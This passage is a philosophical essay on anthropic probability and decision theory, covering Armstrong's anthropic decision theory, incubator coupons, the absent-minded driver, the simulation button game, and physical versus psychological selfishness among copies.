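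The remaining problem is choosing a payoff rule, though a practical purpose sometimes supplies one. In Winkler's example, Charlie wakes in the dark after taking a sleeping pill. If at every waking he bets on whether the pill worked, he wins or loses money twice when it fails, so he should bet at the thirder's odds. If at every waking he instead messages a friend about the pill, and the friend acts only on the morning message, he should write as if the chance that the pill worked were 1/2.

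But Charlie might have no bet to make and no friend to advise, and simply wonder whether the pill worked. He could still imagine a bet, and one can argue that a belief with no possible consequences is hardly a belief. He would have to choose, though, whether the imagined bet pays at every waking or once a night. Wanting to be accurate doesn't settle this, because he would still have to decide whether to add his errors or average them. That decision fixes w, the weight of a failed pill, and therefore his answer.

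## Choosing by values over whole worlds

Charlie only wanted to be right, so he had no basis for weighting his errors. Someone making a decision usually has more definite goals. Armstrong proposed in 2011, and restated in 2017, that these goals are enough to settle anthropic problems without a credence about where or when one is. Suppose Beauty can say how good each complete course of the experiment would be, counting every gain and loss she cares about. She can then use the coin's known chance of 1/2 to work out which way of choosing does best on average.

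He calls this anthropic decision theory. An agent first finds the linked decisions, which are choices that copies must make the same way because they reason identically from the same information. She treats them as a single choice and picks the policy with the highest expected utility over whole worlds, without needing a probability that today is Monday.

### The price of a coupon

The incubator creates one person if its coin lands heads and two if it lands tails. Suppose each person can buy a coupon for £x that pays £1 if the coin landed tails. On tails, both people buy or neither does. If they buy, each gains £(1 − x), while on heads the only buyer loses £x.

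An agent who adds up people's gains values the policy of buying at

½(−x) + ½ × 2(1 − x) = 1 − (3/2)x

so she should buy at any price below £2/3. An agent who averages people's gains values it at

½(−x) + ½(1 − x) = ½ − x

so she should buy below £1/2. The two agents agree about the coin, and neither has an opinion about which room she is in. They differ over whether a pound each for two people is twice as good as a pound for one.

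Intermediate views are possible too. If a gain to both copies counts k times as much as the same gain to one, the highest acceptable price is k/(1 + k). Here k has the same role in the calculation as w, the weight that the researchers gave to Beauty's penalty after tails, but k depends on what the agent values. Sometimes her purpose determines k. If everyone in the incubator sends their winnings to the same charity, the charity receives both payments after tails, so k is 2 and they should pay up to £2/3.

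Armstrong shows that if an agent values outcomes by averaging, the highest price she will pay depends on how many other people exist. If she cares about the average over everybody, including Ω people who have no part in the experiment, that price is 2(1 + Ω)/(4 + 3Ω). This is 1/2 if there is nobody else, about 0.65 if there are ten others, and very nearly 2/3 if there are millions. SSA's answer shifts in the same way as the reference class grows, and Neal objected to letting an ethical judgement about who belongs in the class affect what one expects to happen. Here the judgement is explicitly ethical and affects only what one buys. It is still odd that ten uninvolved strangers should raise the price she will pay for a coupon, but this is a reason to doubt that averaging is the right way to value outcomes.

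### Why copies should choose as one

In the original experiment, Beauty can do this calculation on Sunday and resolve to act on it, but the people in the incubator had no earlier time at which to do so. Armstrong argues that this makes no difference. He imagines that Beauty wakes with no memory of anything before Monday, and that someone offers to sell her those memories back for long enough to make her decision. It seems she shouldn't pay, since nothing in them would help her choose. If so, a person who never had such memories should choose as she does.

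His earlier post *Anthropic Decision Theory III* makes a more direct assumption, that identical agents with the same knowledge and preferences decide as if one agent controlled all their choices. Wei Dai had similarly suggested in *no need for anthropic reasoning*, a 2001 mailing list post, that you consider what would follow from each option if all instances of you chose it. Brian Tomasik reached much the same position in a 2015 addition to *anthropics without reference classes*. He now thinks of himself as the collection of all his copies and uses ordinary prior probabilities to decide between hypotheses.

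A commenter on the 2011 post objects that Beauty, once woken, knows something she didn't know on Sunday, so she may reasonably choose differently. The reply in the thread is that on Sunday she should choose a rule for what to do given each thing she might learn. But someone who believes in updating can still ask why she should follow the rule after learning something that makes another choice look better.

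One answer comes from a puzzle by the forum writer Psy-Kosh that involves no copies or amnesia. Ten people all want to help the same charity. Someone tosses a fair coin and, without revealing the result, makes one of them a "decider" if it lands heads, or nine of them if it lands tails. Each decider learns only that they are a decider, and says yes or no. If all the deciders say yes, the charity gets $100 on heads and $1,000 on tails. If they all say no, it gets $700 either way.

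Before the toss, the ten should agree to say no, because yes is worth only ½($100) + ½($1,000) = $550, while no is worth $700. If you then learn that you are a decider, your credence in tails should be 0.9, because being a decider is nine times as likely on tails. Yes now seems to be worth 0.1($100) + 0.9($1,000) = $910. But every decider can reason this way, and if they all say yes, the charity still averages only $550. Hardly anyone would dispute the credence of 0.9. The problem comes from also assuming that your own yes brings in the whole $1,000, when eight other deciders are assuming the same about theirs. Under anthropic decision theory, you still say no.

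This reasoning is harder to apply to people who are merely similar. Armstrong defines a linking as a restriction on the decisions that two agents could jointly reach, and calls it self-confirming if the agents' belief in it would make it true. Two identical people who believe they will choose alike do choose alike. If they believe they will choose differently, they still reason identically and choose alike, so that linking is not self-confirming. Armstrong supposes that each buyer has an even chance of liking the coupon's colour and therefore valuing the coupon five pence more. The buyers can still rely on choosing alike when the price is below £2/3 or more than five pence above it, but not in between, where the colour might sway one of them. Agents who differ in more important ways might have to negotiate over how to divide their gains, and Armstrong leaves that problem open.

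A causal decision theorist can reject all of this, since buying a coupon in one room does not cause anyone to buy one in the other. Armstrong replies that she would still want other agents, including her own future copies, to choose as though their decisions were linked. He claims only that his theory brings practical gains to those who follow it, not that it is the ideal theory of choice. He describes it as the anthropic version of updateless decision theory, in which an agent follows the policy that looked best before she learned anything. Updateless decision theory remains controversial. *coherent care* defends it without claiming that it is perfect, and mentions friends who have yet to be persuaded.

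### The philosopher and the end of the world

The Presumptuous Philosopher told physicists to stop experimenting because the theory with more observers was almost certainly true. Suppose the physicists consider two theories equally likely, one implying a universe with a single such philosopher and the other a universe with a trillion trillion of them. A philosopher who averages gains will bet at even odds. One who adds them up will accept odds of up to a trillion trillion to one on the larger universe, because if that universe is real, all her counterparts win the bet too. Armstrong thinks this is no more counterintuitive than other cases of maximising expected utility with enormous stakes and tiny probabilities.

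However, the physicists may not notice much difference. Suppose the experiment costs each philosopher £1, and that if she skips it and assumes the larger universe, she will lose £m in the smaller one through acting on a false theory. There are N philosophers in the larger universe. Adding up the costs, the experiment is worth running only if

½(1) + ½N < ½m

which means that m must exceed N + 1, or about a trillion trillion pounds. So she will still tell the physicists to cancel it. She no longer claims to know which theory is true, and this removes the most objectionable part of what she said. But anyone who disliked her advice as well as her reason for giving it should blame the adding up. If she averaged, the experiment would be worthwhile whenever m was more than £2.

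For the Doomsday argument, Armstrong compares two coupons. One pays £1 if a certain event occurs that would ensure humanity's survival. The other pays £1 if an unrelated event of the same probability, p, occurs. If humanity survives there will be Ω people in all, and otherwise there will be ω. To someone who averages over all these people, the survival coupon is worth p/Ω and the unrelated one is worth

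p[p/Ω + (1 − p)/ω]

With Neal's populations of 10¹⁴ and 10¹¹, and p = 1/2, the second coupon is worth about 500 times as much as the first. Someone who adds up gains is indifferent between them.

The averaging agent considers survival exactly as likely as the unrelated event, but she avoids the survival coupon because a pound raises the average less when more people exist. To an onlooker, this looks like fear of extinction. Armstrong calls it a quirk of her preferences, and this explanation does remove the alarming claim that we are likely to die out early. But the factor by which SSA raises the odds of the short future now appears in her values instead. She values a pound in the short future a thousand times as much as a pound in the long one, and SSA raises the odds of the short future by the same factor.

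### What choices cannot reveal

The numbers match because of a general feature of expected utility. An act's expected utility is a sum over worlds, where each term is the world's probability multiplied by the act's utility there. If you double a world's probability relative to the others and halve all the utilities in it, the ranking of acts stays the same. You can therefore infer only the product of probability and utility from someone's choices.

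Economists and statisticians know this as the problem of state-dependent utility, which Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane analysed in 1990. Suppose a woman is indifferent between getting $1 if a certain bill passes and getting $1 if it fails. An observer who thinks in dollars might infer that she gives the bill a probability of 1/2 of passing. But suppose a dollar will buy 100 yen if the bill passes and 200 yen if it fails. She must then be indifferent between 100 yen if it passes and 200 yen if it fails, and an observer who thinks in yen would infer a probability of 2/3. The observers disagree about the same preferences because the first assumes that a dollar is worth the same to her in both cases and the second assumes this about a yen.

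The number of copies in the incubator plays the same role as the exchange rate. The table shows the most an agent should pay for the coupon, given her probabilities and how many of the coupons bought after tails she counts towards her own gain.

| Probabilities of heads and tails | Coupons counted after tails | Highest price |
|---|---|---|
| SSA: 1/2, 1/2 | her own | £1/2 |
| SIA: 1/3, 2/3 | her own | £2/3 |
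| SSA: 1/2, 1/2 | both | £2/3 |
| SIA: 1/3, 2/3 | both | £4/5 |

Someone who pays £2/3 could therefore be a thirder who thinks only of her own coupon or a halfer who counts both, and we can't tell which from her purchases. The price of £4/5 comes from counting the second person twice, first in the probability and then in the payoff. That price is hard to defend if the money goes to charity, because at £0.75, say, a policy of buying gains the charity £0.50 after tails and loses it £0.75 after heads.

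The same error can occur when the number of people is fixed. In Paul Christiano's example, which Anthony DiGiovanni discusses in *In defense of anthropically updating EDT* (2024), a calculator that is right 99% of the time reports that a mathematical statement is true. If the statement otherwise seems as likely to be true as false, you should presumably be 99% confident in it. But suppose a great many copies of you across a large universe are consulting similar calculators, and you care about their total winnings. The share of copies who got the same report as you is 99% if the statement is true and 1% if it is false. If you multiply your odds of 99 to 1 by the ratio of these shares, which is also 99, you will bet as if you were 99.99% sure.

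The measure therefore seems to have reappeared as a pattern of caring. An agent who adds up gains acts like a thirder, and one who averages them acts like a halfer, if the thirder and halfer each consider only their own coupon. If people could find out their values only by asking how they would bet in the incubator, choosing between adding and averaging would just be choosing between SIA and SSA, and the theory would fail the test for a hidden choice.

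Another way to find out is to imagine a trustee who stands outside the machine and decides, before the toss, whether everyone it creates will buy a coupon. She knows who and where she is, and halfers and thirders agree that she should give heads a probability of 1/2. The price she will pay on the others' behalf therefore shows how she compares a gain to one person with a gain to two. People also make such comparisons outside anthropic puzzles, for example when they judge policies that affect how many people will be born. Someone who has a view about such policies can apply it to the incubator, so she has no new choice to make there.

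This method requires a probability that everyone accepts. A coin toss has one, but a choice between two theories about the size of the universe may not. If a physicist bets heavily on the larger universe, we may be unable to tell whether she thinks it is more likely or cares more about what happens in it.

### The absent-minded driver

One well-known problem doesn't require a choice between adding and averaging. Piccione and Rubinstein introduced it in their 1997 paper, alongside the early version of Beauty's problem. A man driving home at night has two exits on his route that look the same, and when he reaches one he won't remember whether he has already passed the other. The first exit leads somewhere dangerous, with a payoff of 0. The second leads home, with a payoff of 4. If he misses both, he spends the night at a motel, with a payoff of 1.

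If he always exits he gets 0, and if he always continues he gets 1. He can do better by leaving it to chance. If he continues with probability q at each exit, his expected payoff is

4q(1 − q) + q² = 4q − 3q²

which is highest when q is 2/3. The plan is then worth 4/3.

Now he is on the road and comes to an exit. Under this plan, he reaches the first exit on every trip and the second on two trips out of three. So of every five exits he comes to, three are first exits and two are second ones. Weighting them in the style of SIA gives a probability of 3/5 that this is the first exit and 2/5 that it is the second. If he reasons causally, he considers only what to do at this exit and assumes that he will follow the plan at any other. Continuing past the first exit is worth ⅓(4) + ⅔(1) = 2, so his two options are worth

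Exit: (3/5)(0) + (2/5)(4) = 1.6
Continue: (3/5)(2) + (2/5)(1) = 1.6

They are equal, so he has no reason to depart from the plan. Robert Aumann, Sergiu Hart and Motty Perry defended this reasoning in a reply to Piccione and Rubinstein. The figure of 1.6 is higher than the plan's value of 4/3 because it averages over exits, so trips that reach the second exit, which have a better average payoff, count twice.

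Other combinations lead him astray. A halfer would divide each trip's probability equally among the exits reached on it, which makes the first exit 2/3 likely. Reasoning causally, he would value exiting at 4/3 and continuing at 5/3, so he would always continue and end up at the motel. Alternatively, suppose he keeps the weights of 3/5 and 2/5 but treats his choice of q as settling what he does at both exits. He now values each q at

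(3/5)(4q − 3q²) + (2/5)(4 − 3q)

This is highest when q is 1/3, where it equals 1.8. But a plan with q set to 1/3 is worth only 1. He has counted the second exit twice, just as the buyer who pays £4/5 counts the second person twice.

The best plan is undisputed here because there is one man with one payoff per trip, and he can find it without any view about which exit he has reached. The weights of 3/5 and 2/5 depend on how often he continues, so he needs the plan to calculate them. A thirder who reasons causally can use them to check that he has no reason to depart from the plan, but he doesn't need them to choose it.

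### Probability as caring

If choices reveal only the product of probability and caring, one might conclude that probability is itself a kind of caring. Wei Dai's *What Are Probabilities, Anyway?* compares this view with three other accounts of the weights we give to possible worlds. The weights could be beliefs about which world is real. If all the worlds are real, they could be beliefs about which one we are in. They could measure how real each world is. Or all the worlds could be real, and the weights could express how much we care about each.

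All four accounts trouble him because the weights seem arbitrary before one has any evidence. Weighting worlds by simplicity, as UDASSA does, only moves the problem to the choice of programming language. He leans towards the fourth account because we allow people to have arbitrary values, though he admits it may just add another hard problem to the ones we already have about values.

If he is right, a halfer and a thirder need not disagree about anything. The halfer cares equally about the heads world and the tails world, while the thirder cares more about worlds with more copies of herself. The puzzle would pass the test of agreement, but so would many ordinary disputes. A commenter on the post asks why he shouldn't care only about worlds in which everything goes his way. Wei Dai answers that people don't have such values. If someone convinced you that every possible world was real, you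 presumably wouldn't spend your savings on lottery tickets, which suggests that you already care more about simple, regular worlds. The commenter concedes that this is a good point but thinks it leaves open what he would actually experience. He adds that he tried wishing for things when he was younger, and it didn't work.

The commenter's worry seems right to me as a matter of ordinary usage -

 someone who never checks her brakes, because she cares little about the worlds in which they fail, has surely made a mistake about her brakes. On the caring account she has only unusual values. Anthropic decision theory does not go this far, since the coin's chance remains a fact about the coin and only the treatment of copies depends on values.

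David Matolcsi takes a position between the two in *Probabilities are not the right concept*. He thinks probabilities are useful for everyday questions such as whether it will rain, but for anthropic questions he asks what the bet or decision is. He shows how much can depend on the bet or decision by letting Beauty bet with chocolate. Each time she wakes, she chooses between getting a piece of chocolate if the coin landed heads and getting one if a new run of a random number generator succeeds, which happens with probability p. Her "probability" of heads is the value of p that would make her indifferent.

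If two pieces, each of which she will forget, are twice as good as one, then ½ = ½p + ½(2p), and p is 1/3. If the second piece adds nothing, she cares only about getting chocolate at least once, so

½ = ½p + ½[1 − (1 − p)²]

and p is about 0.382. One might have expected 1/2 from someone who gives no weight to repetition. She gets a lower figure because the generator gives her two chances after tails. If a single run of the generator decided both wakings, p would be 1/2. Matolcsi himself thinks two forgotten chocolates are somewhat better than one but less than twice as good, which puts his answer between 0.333 and 0.382. He regards this as a strange way for a probability to behave, and takes it as a reason to stop asking for one.

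### Forming beliefs first

DiGiovanni thinks this order is backwards. He argues that an agent should first work out what she believes, using principles that concern only belief, and then choose whatever has the best expected consequences. He asks whether you would give up having beliefs if your whole life consisted of one decision, with no repeated bets and no bookie to exploit you. Presumably you would still want to know how things were likely to turn out.

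He also objects to choosing a measure for the bets it leads to. As the table shows, a thirder who adds up gains bets well if she counts only her own coupon and badly if she counts both. Someone who picked her credences to avoid bad bets would therefore have to change her mind about the coin whenever she changed her mind about causal versus evidential decision theory, or about how much she cared for her copies. DiGiovanni can't think of any other subject on which beliefs should depend on values like this. In a later post, *How to not do decision theory backwards*, he criticises the general habit of starting from a verdict about what to do and using it to justify principles.

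This is a good argument against adopting SIA or SSA on the grounds that doing so wins bets. It has less force against Armstrong, who adopts neither. His agent doesn't use a credence about which room she is in, so she isn't adjusting one to suit her values.

DiGiovanni accepts that an evidential thirder who takes one bet on Sunday and another on waking can be sure to lose money. He replies that if Beauty could bind herself on Sunday, she would commit to refusing the second bet. If she couldn't, he says, she does think tails more likely when she wakes, and the combined loss doesn't show that accepting the second bet is a mistake. The position is consistent, but in Psy-Kosh's puzzle it means that deciders who had made no binding promise would say yes, and the charity would get $150 less on average than if they said no.

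He also argues that refusing to update brings trouble of its own. Ten people enter a room, and God picks one of them at random and tosses a coin. If it lands heads, only that person gets a red jacket, and if it lands tails, all ten do. Everyone in red may accept a deal that pays $(1 + C) on heads and costs $1 on tails. You find that you are wearing red. If you care only about your own money and leave heads at 1/2, you will accept whenever C is above 0. But before the jackets were handed out, you had only a one-in-ten chance of getting the deal on heads, so the policy of accepting was worth

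½ × (1/10)(1 + C) − ½(1)

which is negative unless C is more than 9. Ordinary updating gives the right answer, since seeing red makes tails ten times as likely as heads.

The example is evidence against ignoring the jacket and then evaluating the deal from the inside. An agent who evaluates the whole policy, including the worlds where she gets no jacket, also refuses the deal unless C is above 9. So the two approaches agree here, as they usually do when the people exist beforehand and each cares about their own money.

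If Beauty is merely curious and nothing depends on the answer, anthropic decision theory leaves her without a credence in heads, while DiGiovanni thinks she should have one. But she still has to choose a measure if she forms beliefs before deciding how to act. DiGiovanni's derivation of the rules depends on how likely "I" was to exist in a given world, a quantity he calls strange. If my existence was certain in any world with suitable conditions, the result is SSA, and if it was more likely in worlds with more observers, the result is SIA. He finds both answers defensible.

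### Several questions with several answers

Armstrong has since withdrawn the claim that anthropic probabilities have no meaning. He now thinks that asking for "the probability" can mean asking any of several questions, each with a correct answer, and that his earlier theory worked because an agent's values determine which one she needs to answer.

To compare the questions, suppose we run the incubator many times and let each person it creates watch random coin flips in their own room. The first question is what fraction of the people are in runs where the incubator's coin landed tails, and SIA's answer is 2/3. The second is what fraction of the runs landed tails, and SSA's answer is 1/2. The third, which corresponds to Neal's method, is what fraction landed tails among the runs that contain someone who has seen exactly the flips I have seen. That fraction is 1/2 before any flips, 3/5 after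 one and 7/11 after two, and it approaches 2/3 as the flips continue.

Each question has its drawbacks. The second needs a reference class once the runs contain other kinds of people. The answer to the third rises however the flips come out, so I can predict today that tomorrow's figure will be higher, and a credence is not supposed to be predictable in that way. The first has a similar problem if the number of exact copies changes predictably.

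Groisman also held that 1/2 and 1/3 answer different questions, but his readers kept arguing about which question Beauty was asking. Armstrong can settle this for at least some agents. An agent who adds up the copies' gains needs to know where most of the copies are, while one who averages the gains needs to know which kind of run this is. A person who wants only a pound for herself has not yet chosen between the questions, because the two people created on tails could express that wish in the same words but each mean a different pound.

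## Preferences that refer to "me"

A wish for a pound "for me" is an indexical preference, meaning one stated with a word such as "I", "here" or "now". People often have such preferences and rarely find them unclear, because everybody knows who is making the wish. Copies who can't tell themselves apart don't know which of them is making the wish, even when they make it themselves. It is still disputed whether a selfish wish made by one of them has any definite content.

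### The button game

*Simulation argument meets decision theory*, by the forum writer pallas, describes a game that depends on such wishes. A woman, X, stands at a computer with two buttons, "sim" and "not sim". If she presses "sim", the computer simulates a thousand exact copies of her. Each copy faces what seems to be the same computer, but pressing its buttons creates no further copies. X and her copies are egoists, meaning each cares only about what she herself receives. Since they reason identically, they all press the same button. The payoffs are as follows.

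| | Presses "sim" | Presses "not sim" |
|---|---|---|
| The original | 1 | 0.9 |
| Each copy | 0.2 | 0.1 |

You are standing at the computer and know the rules, but you don't know whether you are X or a copy. Which button should you press?

Whoever you are, "sim" gives you 0.1 more than "not sim". In decision theory, this means "sim" dominates "not sim", which is normally a very good reason to choose it. An altruist who adds up everyone's payoffs will also press "sim", since the total is then 1 + 1,000 × 0.2 = 201, compared with 0.9 if X presses "not sim" and remains alone.

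But a selfish agent can also argue for "not sim". If she presses "sim", then so does everyone else, and there are 1,001 people she might be. Giving each the same probability, she expects

(1 + 1,000 × 0.2) / 1,001 = 201/1,001

or about 0.2. If she presses "not sim", the computer has made no copies, so she must be the original and will get 0.9. On this reasoning she should leave "sim" alone, although it would pay her more whoever she turned out to be.

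This calculation doesn't require a choice between SSA and SIA, because once she has settled on a button, all the people she might be live in the same world. It also doesn't require her to give each of them equal credence. If c is her credence that she is the original, given that everyone presses "sim", then she expects c + 0.2(1 − c), which is more than 0.9 only if c is above 7/8.

One commenter suspects the reasoning is circular, because the right button depends on how likely she is to be a simulation, which depends on which button she presses, which depends on which button she decides is right. Another replies that she can suppose she presses "sim" and calculate what she would expect, do the same for "not sim", and compare the two numbers.

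### Making things worse or only expecting worse

The conflict resembles Newcomb's problem, in which a very reliable predictor offers you two boxes. The first holds $1,000. The second holds $1 million if the predictor expected you to take only the second box, and nothing if it expected you to take both. The money is already in place, so taking both boxes gets you $1,000 more whatever the second one holds. But people who take only the second box nearly always leave with $1 million, while people who take both nearly always leave with $1,000.

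A causal decision theorist takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem, and she also presses "sim". She doesn't think that pressing a button can change who she already is, so she holds fixed her credence that she is the original, which makes "sim" worth 0.1 more. An evidential decision theorist's credence that she is the original depends on her choice. It is 1/1,001 if she presses "sim" and 1 if she doesn't, so she prefers "not sim".

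In Newcomb's problem, people who take one box get a million, but nobody gains by pressing "not sim", since X gets 0.9 instead of 1 and the copies, who would have got 0.2 each, never exist. One commenter in the thread, assuming that you are whoever has your body, argues that you should press "sim". Pressing it lowers what you expect to get only because it leaves you unsure whether you are the original, and doesn't make you any worse off. The commenter compares this to erasing the best evidence of global warming from everyone's mind, which would make people expect less of a catastrophe without making one less likely. Another commenter is reminded of Simpson's paradox, in which a treatment helps both mild and severe cases but looks harmful overall because doctors mostly give it to severe cases. Similarly, pressing "sim" is better for both originals and copies, but most of the people who press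 it are copies, who get less.

Another commenter in the thread applies evidential reasoning to death. If we commit to simulating our ancestors one day and giving each simulated person a pleasant afterlife, we seem to raise the probability that we are simulations with a pleasant afterlife to come. The commenter suspects that something is wrong with this argument but can't identify it. The comparison with global warming suggests the problem is that the commitment changes what we should expect without improving anyone's prospects.

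The comparison isn't perfect, because pressing "sim" changes what X believes and also creates a thousand people who each get only a small reward. One commenter, who changed sides more than once, asks whether you would still press it if the copies received a horrible punishment instead. Suppose each copy gets −100 if she presses "sim" and −100.1 if she presses "not sim". Dominance still favours "sim", but anyone who thinks she might be about to find herself among the copies will hesitate. If she is the original, she has no selfish reason to hesitate, since other people will do the suffering.

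Two other commenters suggest reversing the copies' payoffs, so that each gets 0.2 for "not sim" and 0.1 for "sim". Neither button is then dominant, and the choice of measure matters again. Suppose each person independently presses "sim" with probability q. A causal egoist will be content with this plan if her credence that she is the original is exactly 1/2, because she then has as much to gain as to lose by pressing "sim". Under SIA, that credence is 1/(1 + 1,000q), which equals 1/2 when q is 1/1,000. Under SSA, it is 1 − (1,000/1,001)q, which equals 1/2 when q is just over 1/2. So an egoist who uses SIA almost never presses "sim" and one who uses SSA presses it about half the time, though they have the same payoffs and the same theory of choice.

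### What a utility function takes as input

One commenter replies to pallas that the game contradicts itself. X and her copies are supposed to be identical, yet the same course of events is worth 1 to one of them and 0.2 to another. The commenter argues that a utility function should assign a number to each complete history of the world, so the history in which everyone presses "sim" has a single value, and identical agents must agree on it. Another commenter concludes that if utility functions can't be defined any other way, egoism among copies is incoherent.

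The function could instead take two inputs, a history and a person in it, so that X and her copies share one utility function. It returns 1 for "I am X, and X presses 'sim'" and 0.2 for "I am a copy, and the copy presses 'sim'". In the terms used for Beauty, it assigns values to centred worlds instead of possible worlds. The commenter who describes this dislikes the idea but sees no obvious way to reject it.

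The charge of contradiction seems too quick. Armstrong gives the example of two nationalists who live in different countries and both believe "my country, right or wrong". If we replace "my" with the name of each country, their preferences differ, but if we keep the pronoun, the two nationalists can be identical and still want different things. Similarly, two identical thermostats can follow the same rule, which is to heat the room they are in when it gets cold, and heat different rooms.

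*Formalizing Preference Utilitarianism in Physical World Models* (2015), which tries to define the preferences of physical structures, includes a structure's position among the inputs because identical structures at different points in history would otherwise have the same utility function, and none could care about its own happiness without caring equally about the others'. As an alternative, the paper mentions applying the function only to the part of history that begins when the structure does. That might separate Monday's Beauty from Tuesday's, but it would not separate two people whom the incubator creates at the same moment.

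A better objection to the second input is that preferences containing it change meaning when the agent is copied. Suppose an agent, D, wants to be king of the universe and is about to be copied. If D's goal is "I am king", the copy, D2, will want to be king too and become D's rival. So D has a reason to change the goal to "D is king" beforehand, because D2 will then help D become king. One commenter argues on these grounds that an agent should always replace the word "I" in its goals with a fixed description, just as it should prevent its goals from drifting over time.

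Someone in the thread replied by asking what happens if I step into the machine and turn out to be D2. I would then spend my life working to make somebody else king. Whether that is a real danger depends on whether there is a fact about which of the two I should expect to be. Still, an egoist might not accept the proposed repair, because replacing "I" with "D" makes the goal stable but also turns it into one that D2 has no selfish reason to pursue.

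### A utility nobody could know

Another complaint in the thread is that a utility function with "I" among its inputs is useless. Utility functions are supposed to guide decisions, and yours can't if you can't know its value for the universe you are in, even in principle, with unlimited computing power. For example, you could know every detail of the history in which everyone presses "sim" and still not know whether it is worth 1 or 0.2 to you, just as Lingens can know everything about the library and not know that he is Lingens.

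This complaint seems to hold only until someone presses the button. In response to the confusion, pallas restated the payoffs in money, so that X receives $10 for "sim" or $9 for "not sim", and each copy receives $2 or $1. Someone who leaves with $10 knows that she was X. Her earlier ignorance was like a lottery ticket holder's before the draw. The complaint applies better to copies who never find out which one they are, such as two people in identical rooms whose lights stay off.

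A more general reply is that people can act sensibly on values they don't know by averaging. For each button, you work out how likely you would be to be each person if you pressed it, then weight the payoffs by those probabilities. The selfish agent got 201/1,001 this way. The commenter who gives this reply adds that the question is whether the answer corresponds to anything meaningful, not whether one can do the calculation.

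One doubt about the weights comes from *Against Self-Location* (2024), which argues that when several centred worlds belong to the same possible world, no way of dividing one's credence among them is rationally compelling. Suppose two copies, one with blue hair and one with green, have not yet seen a mirror. If a copy can identify herself as the one on the left, she can wonder whether the person on the left has blue hair, which is ordinary uncertainty about which possible world is actual. The difficulty arises when she can pick herself out only as "me". If the argument is right, a player who presses "sim" need not think it only 1/1,001 likely that she is X, and a player who is more than 7/8 confident of being X can press the button without making a mistake.

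One commenter also questions the payoffs, and thinks the calculation compares the utilities of different agents as if they belonged to one agent. Suppose X is a machine that wants paperclips and will get either ten or nine, while each copy is a human who will save either two million lives or one million. If you don't know which you are, you have to decide how many lives a paperclip is worth before you can calculate your expected utility.

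Restating everyone's payoff in dollars makes this problem less obvious but doesn't remove it. X wants dollars for X, and each copy wants them for herself. To average the amounts, we must assume that a dollar is worth as much to you if you are a copy as it is if you are X. This is an assumption about how to compare gains to different people, like the assumption that a dollar is worth the same whether or not the bill passes. A commenter ran into the same problem when trying to solve the game by having the agent choose as if she controlled every copy's decision. Such an agent should bring about the best outcome, but the commenter could not say whom it should be best for.

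### Two ways to be selfish

In *Anthropic Decision Theory IV*, Armstrong (2011) grouped selfish agents with averaging ones and concluded that both should pay up to £1/2 for the incubator's coupon, which pays £1 if the coin landed tails. When two people each receive £1, the average rises by only £1, and a selfish person among them is also only £1 better off.

The forum writer Beluga objected to this by imagining a gnome in each of the incubator's rooms, waiting there before the coin toss. If a person appears, the gnome adopts that person's goals and offers advice. A person is twice as likely to appear in a given room if the coin lands tails, so a gnome who sees one should be 2/3 confident of tails, and should advise a selfish person to pay up to £2/3. Like Grumpy with his telephone, the gnome is there whatever happens, so it can update in the ordinary way. Armstrong replied that gnomes introduce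 their own anthropic problem, since their advice would change if the number of gnomes depended on the coin. Beluga answered that the number has to be fixed, because a gnome is meant to be an observer whose own existence is not in question.

Another forum writer, lackofcheese, then showed that the argument works without gnomes. In this version, the two people who exist after tails are Jack and Roger. After heads, only one of them exists, and it is equally likely to be either. If they always buy the coupon for £x, Jack can value the results in two ways.

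| | Probability | Jack cares only about Jack | Jack also cares about a lone Roger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads, only Jack exists | 1/4 | −x | −x |
| Heads, only Roger exists | 1/4 | 0 | −x |
| Tails, both exist | 1/2 | 1 − x | 1 − x |

In the third column, Jack is indifferent to a world without him, as one might expect of a selfish man. The coupon is worth

¼(−x) + ¼(0) + ½(1 − x) = ½ − ¾x

so he should buy it at any price below £2/3. In the last column it is worth ½(−x) + ½(1 − x) = ½ − x, so he should buy below £1/2.

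Armstrong argues that the man in the last column can still count as selfish, even though he minds losing money that Roger would lose, because Jack and Roger are exactly alike and their names are only labels. After heads, one person exists, with Jack's memories, character and wishes, and it is hard to say what would be different if this person were "really" Roger. Armstrong asks whether you would treat a friend differently if you learned that they were a perfect copy and that the original had never existed.

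Armstrong calls the first kind of agent physically selfish and the second psychologically selfish, after two theories of personal identity. You are whoever has your body on the physical theory, and whoever continues your memories and character on the psychological one. Both agents ignore the other copy when both copies exist, and they differ only in how they value a world where the other copy exists alone. If nobody ever makes a copy, they behave identically.

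He concludes from this that asking which of them is genuinely selfish is pointless. "I care about my own future and nobody else's" specifies values only for worlds where each person has a single future. Any complete utility function that agrees with it in those worlds can equally be called selfish. He compares "selfish" to "featherless biped", a partial description that people mistake for a full definition.

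A commenter doubts that this follows. Suppose two early humans agree that sparrows, crows and pigeons are birds, then meet a penguin and argue about whether it is one, since it doesn't fly. Their agreement about the earlier cases doesn't show that the new one has no best answer. Similarly, one way of extending "selfish" to copies may be more natural than the others. But a biologist who classes the penguin as a bird can appeal to its ancestry and anatomy, and nobody in the discussion offers a comparable fact about Jack.

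### Selfishness in the button game

The distinction also explains much of the disagreement about pallas's game. Suppose each of the 1,001 possible people has a name. You don't know yours, and you are physically selfish, so you care only about the person with your name. If the policy is to press "sim", all 1,001 people exist and you expect 201/1,001. If the policy is to press "not sim", only X exists, and you are unlikely to be X. Let C be the value you give to a world in which you never exist. You then expect

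(0.9 + 1,000C) / 1,001

If C is 0, pressing "sim" is better by a factor of more than 200, and you agree with the altruist who adds up payoffs. If you are psychologically selfish, a world where X exists alone is worth 0.9 to you whatever your name is, so you prefer "not sim".

The value of C makes no difference to the coupon decision, because buying a coupon doesn't affect who exists. A commenter on Armstrong's account points out that C does matter when a choice affects whether you exist. Here the two policies are equally good for a physically selfish player when C is 0.2001. So she should press "sim" unless she thinks never existing is at least slightly better than existing as a copy with a payoff of 0.2. A person who has only ever asked what she wants for herself may have no opinion about this.

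Armstrong's distinction passes the test of agreement, because anyone who knows a player's utility function can work out which button she should press. It also helps explain why "selfish" seemed to have a single meaning. In ordinary life, the person who will have my body tomorrow will also remember today and is the person my choices can most affect, so we have never had to decide which of these relations selfish concern is about. Armstrong adds that evolution would have favoured strong concern for this future person, since whatever happens to my body happens to the genes in it.

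The test for a hidden choice is harder to pass. Someone who either adds or averages gains can find out which they do by imagining a trustee who sets a policy for everyone the incubator creates. This doesn't work for selfish people, as Beluga observes about a similar figure, a benevolent creator. A trustee can adopt a goal that Jack and Roger share, but when each wants a pound for himself, they have no shared goal to adopt. If choosing between the two kinds of selfishness just means choosing between £2/3 and £1/2, then the dispute about the word "me" is the old dispute about the measure.

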